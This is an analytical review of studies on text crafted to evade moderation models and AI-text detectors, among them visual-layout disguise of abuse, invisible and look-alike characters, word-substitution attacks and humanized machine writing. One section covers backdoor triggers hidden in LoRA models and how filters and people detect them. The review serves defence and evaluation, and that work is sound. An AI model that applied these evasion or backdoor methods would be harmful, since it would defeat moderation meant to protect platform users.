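Yang and colleagues also tested four older classifiers from the BERT family, which flagged 60% to 68.5% of the plain sentences. They caught 15% to 20% of the disguised texts on the first attempt and 12% to 16% on all three attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of detection, only 0.3% to 0.8% of texts would have been caught all three times. These classifiers must have caught largely the same texts each time, perhaps because they react to particular abusive words wherever they appear. With the newer systems, presenting a text differently usually did help it evade detection.

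The language models in the test included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama Guard 3, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Some are also small, cheap versions. A current model that receives a picture of the post may do much better, so these rates apply to one generation of moderation systems.

### What the visual cues add

Part of the evasion comes from the surrounding text rather than the visual styling. One commercial system missed about 28% of plain abusive sentences on their own. It missed about 70% when Yang and colleagues mixed the sentences, still unstyled, into harmless reviews, and 99% when they added the most recognisable style. The surrounding text therefore accounts for roughly 42 points of the increase and the styling for 29.

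The harmless text could work by diluting the abuse or by interrupting the sentence. Yang and colleagues plotted encodings of the disguised texts and found that those with little harmless text lay close to openly abusive texts, while those with a lot lay close to harmless ones, which suggests dilution. However, evasion rates on two commercial systems stayed between 92% and 100% over a wide range of proportions. The amount of harmless text therefore made little difference to the final decision, so interruption may matter more.

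It is less clear why styling should affect a detector. A cue such as colour may reach the detector as formatting codes or not at all. If a platform strips the codes before moderation, the colour cannot affect the detector's decision. The extra 29 points may therefore depend on the form in which a system receives the text.

For people, the cues probably matter much more. Without them, a reader would have to pick out the unmarked words of an insult from a review. Yang and colleagues tested only styled texts with readers, so their data do not measure how far recognition would fall without the cues. Testing readers on the unstyled version would show whether the cues mainly evade the detector or mainly restore a message that the surrounding text hides from everyone.

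If detectors and people used the same signals, the presentations that readers recognised most often would also be the ones that detectors caught most often. Yang and colleagues report that the two were only weakly aligned. But they compared only the 21 presentations that had survived the first round, all with recognition rates between 72% and 92%. Selecting a narrow range like this weakens a correlation. If r is the correlation across all presentations and u is the spread of recognition among the selected ones divided by the spread among all of them, the expected correlation in the selected group is

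r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For example, if r is 0.6 and u is 0.4, r′ is only 0.29. Several systems also caught almost nothing, which leaves little variation for recognition to predict. The results show that readable texts can evade detection, but the relationship could be stronger across all 108 presentations.

### Readers miss a change that software can find

Text can also look normal on screen but contain unusual characters. Computers store text as numeric codes, and different sequences of codes can look the same when displayed. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studies four kinds of change that exploit this: invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, control codes that alter the display order, and control codes that delete neighbouring characters from the display.

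The experiments tested four kinds of hidden character changes on eight models across five tasks, with at most five changes per text in the main tests. On 250 toxic sentences, three of the four kinds reduced the performance of an open toxicity classifier by up to 75%. The fourth had no effect, probably because the classifier ignores the characters involved. In a separate test on sentence pairs, with up to ten changes, the hidden changes succeeded about as often as five older attacks whose changes readers can see.

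Boucher and colleagues call a change imperceptible if a standard display shows no difference, or if the difference is too subtle for an average reader to notice in common fonts. The first condition can be checked without a user study because the displayed text is identical, but the second depends on what people notice. For look-alike letters, the researchers relied on an official list from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for character codes. They suggest that a vision model or a pixel-by-pixel comparison could replace human readers. Such a comparison would have to cover the fonts readers use, because two letters may look identical in one font and different in another.

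Reading more closely doesn't help when the altered text looks identical to the original, but a program can inspect the character codes. It can also turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software, so that the model receives only what a person would see. When Boucher and colleagues tried this on 500 altered sentences for each kind of change, it stopped all the attacks of three kinds and most of those that used look-alike letters. However, recognition errors lowered a translation model's score on ordinary text by 6.2%.

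Character recognition would probably not be enough against the attack by Yang and colleagues, because it usually turns an image back into a line of words and drops the cues that show readers which words belong together.

Human moderators do not always read the original post either. Boucher and colleagues imagine a platform whose moderators rely on machine translation because they cannot read the language of a campaign that incites violence. Hidden characters could mislead the toxicity detector and also garble the translation, so the moderators would see nonsense while the intended audience read the posts normally.

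### Changes that neither readers nor filters notice

An attack that replaces ordinary words with other ordinary words leaves no strange codes in the text, so if the new words fit, both readers and software may miss the change. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) tried to produce such texts in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*. They first ran an existing attack on four film reviews and found that as the target model's confidence in the correct label fell, the number of replaced words rose quickly and the text became less similar to the original. An attack optimized only for success therefore tends to produce conspicuous texts.

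Their own program, HydraText, pursues three goals at once. If S is the set of replacements, it tries to maximise

(f₁(S), f₂(S), f₃(S)),

where f₁ measures how well the text misleads the target model, f₂ is minus the number of replaced words, and f₃ is the similarity to the original in meaning. One candidate is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Suppose two candidates mislead the model equally well. A candidate with two replacements and a similarity of 0.95 beats one with five replacements and a similarity of 0.90. If the second had a similarity of 0.97, neither would beat the other.

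In experiments on five target models with 44,237 attacked texts, HydraText succeeded about as often as five other attacks and changed the texts less noticeably. Its texts also did better on validity and naturalness than those of the competing attacks in a human evaluation. Doing better than other attacks is a modest standard, because readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected nearly half or more of the texts from every attack they saw. Readers are more likely to miss changes made by a higher-ranked attack, but the ranking does not show how often readers and a tampering detector miss the same text.

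Studies of machine-written text show more directly that human readers and automatic detectors can both fail. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on whether people can recognise AI-generated content, includes an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers judged academic texts that had not been specially disguised. The lecturers correctly identified 57% of the machine-written texts and 64% of the human ones, a d′ of only about 0.5. The automatic detectors also did only slightly better than chance. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), text written at a professional level was especially hard to classify.

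### When a fluency filter and readers disagree

A text can pass an automatic test of fluency and still strike people as odd. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model and later activates with a trigger, such as a certain sentence or topic. Text with a trigger is not adversarial in the usual sense, because it affects only a model that someone has tampered with, but it also has to avoid detection by both software and people.

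The ONION filter, which looks for words that make a text less predictable to a language model, flagged 5.31% of the texts with one of the two sentence triggers and 3.39% of the texts with the other. It flagged none of the texts with topic triggers and none of the clean texts.

The researchers then asked 34 students to find the triggers. For each backdoor, participants saw five texts and chose the one they thought contained the trigger, judging only by how natural it seemed, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the sentence trigger that the filter had flagged in 3.39% of texts, 97.1% of participants chose correctly. ONION works word by word and does best with isolated rare words, so it usually missed this fluent sentence, but people noticed that the sentence did not suit the subject and style of the text around it.

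When the researchers reworded that trigger to fit its context, only 44.1% of participants found it, and 23.5% found a reworded version of the other sentence trigger. Corrected for guessing, the detection rates are 96% for the original sentence, 30% for its reworded version and 4% for the other reworded trigger. People would probably notice fewer triggers in practice, because participants knew that one text in each set had a trigger and could compare it with four clean ones.

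Participants did worse than guessing on the topic triggers. The trigger was the subject of the text, so there was no odd sentence to find, and both the participants and the filter missed it.

Another detector in the study, LLMScan, examines a model's internal computation instead of the fluency of the text. It identified 72% and 89% of tampered cases with sentence triggers, but only 22% and 25% of those with topic triggers. It wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of clean cases. A detector that uses different evidence may therefore catch a text that another misses.

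### Experienced readers and disguised machine writing

Most people cannot reliably recognise machine writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50% to 52%, and another study in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Regular use of language models seems to help far more than training.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) collected judgments on 300 English articles, half written by people and half by language models. The machine-written articles had the same titles as the human ones and similar lengths. Some were paraphrased to disguise them, or written by a model instructed to write more like a human.

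Nine people judged the first 60 articles. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing detected 56.7% of the machine-written articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. The five frequent users detected 92.7% and wrongly flagged 4%, for a d′ of about 3.2. Readers of the word-replacement attacks in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues had a d′ of 1.05. The four inexperienced people were nearly as confident as the five frequent users, with average ratings of 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5.

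The experienced readers then judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Readers and detectors differed most on the hardest batch, where the model o1-pro wrote in a disguised style. Each figure for detected articles in the table covers 30 texts.

| Judge | Detected, ordinary GPT-4o articles | Detected, disguised o1-pro articles | False alarms in the disguised batch |
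|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram, version for disguised text | 100% | 96.7% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 46.7% | 3.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 6.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a guide to the readers' clues | 100% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The detectors matched the readers on ordinary articles. Disguising the articles defeated most of the detectors, but not the readers or Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram scored 96.7% and the readers 100%, a difference of one article out of 30.

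The vote also hides large differences between individuals. One of the five readers detected none of the disguised articles, and the other four detected between 87% and 100%. A majority needs three votes, so the group could succeed without that reader. If the readers' errors were independent, their individual rates would predict a majority detection rate of about 97%, close to the observed 100%. An organisation that hired only one experienced reader could not count on matching the group's detection rate.

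Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader in a first group of five and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so these readers were not a random sample of people who use language models. The results show what some experienced people can do. Each article cost $2 per reader.

The readers explained their decisions by pointing to words that models overuse, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that people often repeat "says" where a model would use "notes" or "explains". Russell and colleagues turned these explanations into a guide for GPT-4o, which then detected only one of the 30 disguised articles. Either the readers also relied on clues they had not described, or GPT-4o could not apply the clues as they did.

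Good detectors can now rival experienced readers on ordinary machine writing. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that, in one comparison, Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages from four models, including Claude Opus 4. The readers in the table therefore have an advantage only over weaker detectors.

In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model rewrote ChatGPT answers to make them seem more human. Light rewriting never made the text harder for a detector to separate from human writing, and generally made it easier, probably because the small model added its own patterns. But heavy rewriting reduced one detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

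*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) found that one such rewriting program made text harder for one detector to recognise but easier for others. A detector called Jev gave a commercial tool's output an average probability of 0.86 of being machine-written, while commercial detectors gave it an average probability of 0.96 of being human-written. Jev's score is hard to interpret without comparable human texts, because it might have flagged those too, but the disagreement shows why reports of evasion rates need to name the detector.

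### Why separate rates do not give a joint rate

An attacker who wants to spread abuse needs texts that readers understand and the detector misses. Yang and colleagues report recognition and evasion separately, so the share of texts that meet both conditions is unknown.

Let a be the recognition rate and b the evasion rate for the same set of texts. The joint rate J, the share of readings in which the reader understands a text that the detector missed, must satisfy

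max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b).

The overlap, J, cannot be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It is smallest when every text that readers fail to understand evades the detector. With 92% recognition and 83.33% evasion, J lies between 75% and 83%.

The range is narrow here because both rates are high. When a and b add up to at least 1, the width of the range equals the smaller of the two failure rates, 1 − a and 1 − b, which here is 8 percentage points. The range can be wide when the rates are lower, as the following table shows for a hypothetical attack with 60% recognition and 60% evasion.

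| Case | Smallest overlap | Recognition and evasion unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers understand, detector misses | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Readers understand, detector catches | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Readers do not understand, detector misses | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Readers do not understand, detector catches | 0% | 16% | 40% |

The separate rates are the same in all three columns, but the attack reaches three times as many readers in the last column as in the first.

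To find the true value, researchers need both results for each text. If r_i is the share of readers who understand text i, and e_i is 1 when the text evades the detector and 0 when it does not, then

J = average of r_i × e_i = ab + cov(r, e).

The covariance, cov(r, e), is positive if readable texts tend to evade detection and negative if they tend to get caught. If it is zero, J is the product of the two rates, or about 77% in the example from Yang and colleagues. Assuming it is zero is risky, because the same feature may affect both readers and the detector. For example, an abusive word left intact may help a person understand the message and also help a classifier catch it.

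The published figures also come from different sets of texts. The 92% comes from 250 answers about five texts. Judging by the reported percentages, the detectors were tested on between 36 and 138 texts for each type of abuse, and the 83.33% applies to one type on one system. The range of 75% to 83% therefore depends on the assumption that people would recognise the message equally often in texts they never saw.

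Yang and colleagues already have much of the data needed for a direct answer. In Round II, 50 people read each of 105 texts, and the researchers also ran detectors on that collection. Matching the two sets of results text by text would give a joint rate for each detector, without exposing anyone else to abuse.

### Two requirements that limit the attacker's choice

An attacker may need readers to understand the message, to overlook the change made to it, or both. Each requirement rules out some texts that would evade the detector.

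If changes must go unnoticed, an attack can't use any that look odd. The remaining changes are often too small to mislead the model, which helps explain why TextFooler's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points when Morris and colleagues tightened its constraints. Requiring readers to understand the message rules out changes that destroy information, even if the result looks ordinary. Yang and colleagues started with 108 presentations and kept only the ten that met their recognition threshold.

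Meeting one requirement can also make the other harder to meet. For example, the inconspicuous attack that Chen and colleagues tested on toxic language removed most of the harmful meaning.

Yang and colleagues point out that attackers can choose presentations that evade detectors better if they accept that some readers will miss the message. On the thirteen systems they tested, attackers had little reason to do so, because readable presentations already evaded detection almost every time. The older classifiers still caught 12% to 16% of texts after three attempts, so they would give attackers more reason to sacrifice readability. An improved detector could therefore reduce harm even from the texts it misses, if attackers had to make those texts harder to read.

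Invisible characters avoid this conflict because readers see exactly the original text. But the characters leave unusual codes in the text, which a simple program can find and remove.

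## Defences that take account of how people read

Software can find invisible characters by checking a text's character codes. Visible alterations are harder to undo because a model doesn't receive much of the information readers use to understand them.

### What a model loses when it receives tokens

Before a language model processes a post, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces, or tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers it learned from how people use that token in the training texts. Nothing in this process records what a character looks like. A person sees "ê" as an "e" with a mark on top, but the model looks up a separate embedding for each of the two characters.

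In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) examined the embeddings one model had learned for individual characters. For most letters, the characters with the most similar embeddings looked nothing like the letter itself, and many were Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a Chinese example in *SinoGlyphBench*, a collection of texts for testing moderation systems. The character 加 ("add") consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). If someone types the two parts side by side, a reader sees a slightly wide 加, but the model receives two characters with unrelated meanings.

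The model may also never receive colour or bold type, and words that form a column on the screen become scattered through one long sequence. A defence that restores altered letters may therefore do nothing against a message that depends on layout.

### An early attack and three defences

Eger and colleagues built a program that gives each character a chosen probability of being replaced by one that looks similar. Six people with native or near-native English then tried to type the original sentences. Even when the program replaced 80% of the characters, they got at least 93% of all characters right on average.

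Language software did much worse than people. With 40% of the characters replaced, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on scored less than 60% of their normal accuracy. A toxicity classifier lost about 30% of its AUC with 90% of the characters replaced, but this percentage understates the damage because a classifier that guesses still has an AUC of 0.5. The programs also did about equally badly on letters with simple accents, which people read almost perfectly, and on stranger substitutes, which people found harder.

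The researchers tested three defences:

- Rule-based recovery replaces each unusual character with the standard letter it most resembles.
- Adversarial training replaces some characters in the training texts, so that the model learns to cope with altered input.
- Visual character embeddings describe each character by its picture, drawn on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels, instead of by how people use it.

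Rule-based recovery almost completely undid the simple accents. For the stranger substitutes, combining adversarial training with visual embeddings usually worked better. With half the characters replaced, adversarial training alone improved the labelling of nouns and verbs by 12 percentage points, measured against normal performance. Visual embeddings alone made the labelling slightly worse, but the combination improved it by about 20 points. Apparently the model had to be trained on altered text before it could use the visual information. Even with the combination, one task stayed below 60% of its normal score when 90% of the characters had changed.

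Comparing characters pixel by pixel also only roughly approximates how people see them. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) points out that this method misses look-alikes that differ in size or position, and that some of the matches it finds are hard for people to recognise. Later researchers have developed all three defences further.

### Normalising the text first

Normalising a text means converting it to a standard form before the classifier receives it. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a program that does this without changing the classifier. The program deletes invisible characters and uses fixed tables to turn look-alike characters and decorative letters into ordinary letters. It also removes punctuation from inside a word if the amount is suspicious, and restores offensive words in which the writer has replaced the middle letters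 with symbols.

The researchers tested normalisation on five hate speech classifiers already trained on texts people wrote to fool such systems. The classifiers averaged 74% on one test set. Invisible characters cut this to 47%, and normalisation restored it to 74%. Normalisation also recovered nearly all the loss from look-alike characters, but it raised the score only from 48% to 58% with extra punctuation and from 48% to 52% with extra spaces. In English, a program can nearly always delete an invisible character safely, but a space or a full stop may belong where it is.

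The program handles about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor, so a million posts would take one processor about 3.6 hours. When a new trick appears, a developer can write one new rule instead of collecting data and retraining the classifier. Scores on unaltered English text hardly changed.

People who adapted to the program got past it easily. Security specialists wrote 98 hateful texts for the test, and for half of the session they could read the program's code. Normalisation raised the average score on these texts only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many of the texts contained changes that the program does not cover. These figures do not support Bitton and colleagues' claim that the program gives sufficient protection against such attackers. Their recommendation to combine normalisation with retraining is more convincing.

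Normalisation only partly defends against the attack by Yang and colleagues, which uses visual cues to pick out an abusive sentence inside a harmless review. Removing the formatting leaves the abusive words scattered through the review, and one commercial system still missed about 70% of these unstyled texts, compared with 99% of styled ones. The researchers add that one kind of emphasis would survive normalisation, and that about 80% of readers recognised the message when it was emphasised this way.

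A platform could remove formatting from the published post as well as from the detector's copy. This would remove the cues that make the message clear to readers, but it would also prevent other users from using formatting for emphasis.

### Training on altered texts that people can read

Training a classifier on recorded misspellings, as in the ANTHRO study, protected it mainly against similar misspellings. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that designed the visual layout attack, tried training on a wider range of changes.

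Researchers took 2,533 abusive Chinese sentences and altered the offensive words in eight ways, such as splitting characters into parts or replacing them with emoji. Four native speakers rated the altered sentences for readability from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3. The average rating was 3.94, and 20,087 texts remained. If the researchers altered every sentence in all eight ways, they discarded fewer than 1% of the results. Nine language models, given instructions in Chinese, detected 72% to 92% of the original sentences but 60% to 86% of the altered ones.

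The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten examples, either by putting them in the prompt or by training the model further on them (fine-tuning). For split characters, the examples in the prompt raised detection from 59% to 87%, and fine-tuning raised it to 98%. But the fine-tuned model also flagged 30.6% of harmless sentences, up from 2.7%, compared with 4.0% when the examples were in the prompt.

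To see what these rates would mean in practice, suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive and disguised in this way.

| Version of the model | Abusive posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59 | 268 | 18% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87 | 395 | 18% |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples | 98 | 3,028 | 3% |

The paper's abstract warns that both methods may make models flag many normal texts, but its own figures show this clearly only for fine-tuning.

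Neither method taught the model to read altered words reliably. People who checked the fine-tuned model's explanations found that it had misinterpreted these words in 43% to 74% of cases, depending on the type of change. The model seems to have become more likely to label any text toxic. Using 20 or 40 examples did not help, though these are still tiny training sets. In the *TaeBench* experiments, adding harmless altered texts to the training data prevented most of a similar rise in false alarms.

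Yang, Cui and colleagues did not compare their training examples with unscreened ones, so it is also unclear how much the readability check contributed. In *TaeBench*, screening made little difference to training.

### Showing the detector an image

A detector that receives a picture of a post has access to the same shapes, colours and positions as a reader. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) reports that moderation systems increasingly use models such as GPT, Gemini and Grok to check images that users submit. To check a text post this way, a system would first have to render it as an image that shows how it appears on the screen.

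The same paper tests eight such models on pictures in which individually harmless typed characters form a harmful shape. Whether the models detected the harmful content depended on the image's resolution. *When Vision Fails* (2023) shows that accents and similar marks in rendered text can also form patterns that mislead both character-recognition software and models that read images.

*SinoGlyphBench* compares text and image input most directly. The researchers took 980 Chinese texts from three earlier collections and sorted them into hostile, abusive, benign and context-dependent. They altered each text in two ways. Decomposition splits a character into its parts, such as 加 into 力 and 口. Cross-script substitution replaces parts with similar symbols from other writing systems, such as Japanese katakana.

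To keep the texts readable, the researchers chose the substitutes by hand and kept only those in which they could still recognise the original character. Two annotators then saw 572 altered characters without any context and named the original 99.13% of the time. They identified every cross-script form correctly, but the published percentages imply that there were only about 30. The test did not include whole sentences, where context would help readers but they would also have to work out where one split character ends and the next begins.

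The researchers tested twelve models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They made 176,916 paired evaluations, each comparing a model's decision on an altered text with its decision on the original under the same conditions. Accuracy was 5.0 percentage points lower on the altered texts. The rate of missed harmful texts rose by 6.1 points, and the rate at which other texts were wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

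Based on the results for each label, the models' accuracy fell from roughly 50% on the original texts to 45% on the altered ones. This fall is the net result of two larger changes. The models kept only 75.7% of their correct decisions, which lowered accuracy by 12 points, but they also got right some texts they had previously got wrong, which raised it by 7 points. Accuracy was low to begin with partly because the labels are debatable. Two annotators who independently labelled all the texts reached a kappa of only 0.333 before the researchers settled the differences.

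Altering the words that decide the label lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, altering the words around them lowered it by 2.1, and altering both lowered it by 8.5. False alarms rose by about 5 points whether the changes affected the deciding words or only the surrounding ones, so unusual writing alone seems to make models more likely to raise an alarm.

Image input improved results for one kind of alteration and worsened them for the other. The published averages cover twelve models for text but only ten for images, so the table uses the ten that accept both. It shows the share of correct decisions that remained correct after the alteration, in a balanced subset of 157 texts.

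| Kind of change | Text input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 82.6% | 78.1% |
| Cross-script substitution | 76.1% | 80.7% |

A picture shows that a katakana symbol resembles part of a Chinese character, which the character codes do not show. With decomposition, the parts are themselves Chinese characters that the model has already learned as text. A picture then adds little information and can introduce new misreadings, so its net effect is close to zero.

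The font can also matter. In a smaller test with two models from one developer, changing the font lowered the share of surviving decisions from 76.5% to 63.3% in one condition but raised it in others, so a platform that renders posts for moderation would need to test its own fonts and image sizes.

Results varied more between models than between the two kinds of input. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept more than 90% of its correct decisions under every kind of alteration when it received text with ordinary instructions, while the weakest result for any model was 43%. Better models may therefore solve much of this problem without a special defence. This may not hold for emphasis and layout, which *SinoGlyphBench* does not test.

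### The cost to ordinary writers

Most people who write in unusual ways are not hiding anything. Yang, Cui and colleagues note that Chinese internet users favour emoji, slang and abbreviations because they help them write quickly, express themselves and feel that they belong. Their fine-tuned model flagged a message in which the writer used emoji to admire someone who runs five kilometres a day and joked that their own legs would break. It classified both the joke and the emoji as offensive.

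Normalisation can damage ordinary writing in other alphabets. A rule that turns Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters would change the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into the English "cop". Eger and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem in English text, where rule-based recovery corrupted some foreign material and slightly lowered scores. Converting only words that mix alphabets would be safer, though it would miss some disguised words. Deleting every invisible character is also risky because Persian and several South Asian languages use some of them to control how letters join, and some emoji depend on them.

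Bitton and colleagues tested only English, so their results do not measure these drawbacks. In the Chinese study, several models caught more abusive sentences when the offensive words were in traditional characters than in simplified ones. If the script itself makes models more likely to flag a sentence, they may also flag more harmless posts from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, where traditional characters are the normal script. The researchers did not test harmless sentences in traditional characters.

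Disguising text can also protect the writer. Eger and colleagues suggest that visually similar spellings could help people keep their privacy or avoid censorship. Wang and colleagues warn against treating irregular writing as a sign of harm, and call for systems that read it better instead of blocking it.

A fair test of any defence needs harmless posts with the same features as the attacks, such as bold words in a sales notice, emoji in a joke or a sentence in two scripts. A defence with a low false alarm rate on plain text may still often flag the people who write such posts, and they are the most likely to suffer from it.

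### Sending cases to people

Human review helps only with posts that the detector scores as uncertain. Suppose a detector scores posts from 0 to 1, and the platform removes those above 0.9 and has people review those between 0.4 and 0.9. A disguised insult that scores 0.6 reaches a reviewer, who can probably read it. One that scores 0.05 stays up without review, because the detector has wrongly scored it as almost certainly harmless.

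Lowering the threshold score at which a system flags a post catches more disguised posts, but also many harmless ones. Yang and colleagues tested different thresholds on systems that give scores and found that even the best thresholds offered little protection. Aggressive thresholds sharply reduced accuracy on an even mix of harmless and abusive texts.

Disagreement between two detectors may be a better reason to ask for human review. If one reads the raw text and the other a normalised or rendered version, a large gap between their scores suggests that the message depends on how the text looks. Platforms can also have people check a small random sample of the posts that passed, which would reveal attacks that no detector suspects. User reports should also help when the person a message insults can still read it. None of the studies of visual attacks discussed here measured how well these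 defences work.

Reviewers need to see a post as its readers will, because a plain-text copy would remove the emphasis and layout that could make abuse obvious.

The work also takes a lot of reviewers' time. If a platform receives a million harmless posts a day and wrongly flags 3% of them, reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each flagged post need 250 hours a day for the false alarms alone. At the fine-tuned model's rate of 30.6%, they would need 2,550 hours. Yang and colleagues add that human moderators read more abuse when automatic filters fail.

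### Does an effective defence need access to the model?

Yang and colleagues argue that effective defences against their attack currently require access to the model's internals. They say instructions and examples in a prompt do not generalise well, and that developers should build knowledge of the visual changes into the model.

The paper found that existing moderation systems failed when the researchers used them unmodified. This shows that the systems need a better defence, but not that the defence must be inside the model. The paper reports no results for a revised prompt, a fine-tuned detector, or a detector given a picture of the post, and it reports the effect of leaving out the styling for only one commercial system.

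Other studies partly support the claim about prompts. In *SinoGlyphBench*, warning the models about disguised characters increased the share of correct decisions that survived by only 1.0 to 1.5 points on average. The warning helped two models from one developer much more, by up to 11 points when they received text. For these two, adding examples of altered characters to the warning gave worse results on fully altered text than the warning alone. In the study by Yang, Cui and colleagues, however, ten examples in a prompt improved detection by 15 to 45 points. Those examples had the same kinds of change as the test, so the gains do not show that a model could handle a new kind.

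The claim about internal access is weaker. Bitton and colleagues restored classifiers' performance with a program that runs before the classifier and needs no access to it. A defender can also send a model an image instead of text without internal access. Even training does not always require internal access, since Yang, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service without seeing the model's internal values. None of these methods has been proven to stop the visual layout attack, but they give a defender more options than the paper considers.

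A simple defence would be a program that collects the emphasised words in reading order and sends them to the detector as a separate text. If emphasis lets a reader pick an insult out of a review, it may let a program do the same. This would not catch every way of presenting a message. An attacker could also emphasise harmless words as a distraction, but the extra emphasis would make the message harder for people to read.

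Yang and colleagues could test this with their existing texts by giving every detector four versions of each post: the original input, a copy without formatting, the emphasised words alone and a screenshot. Running harmless posts with ordinary emphasis through the same tests would show how many innocent writers each defence would affect.
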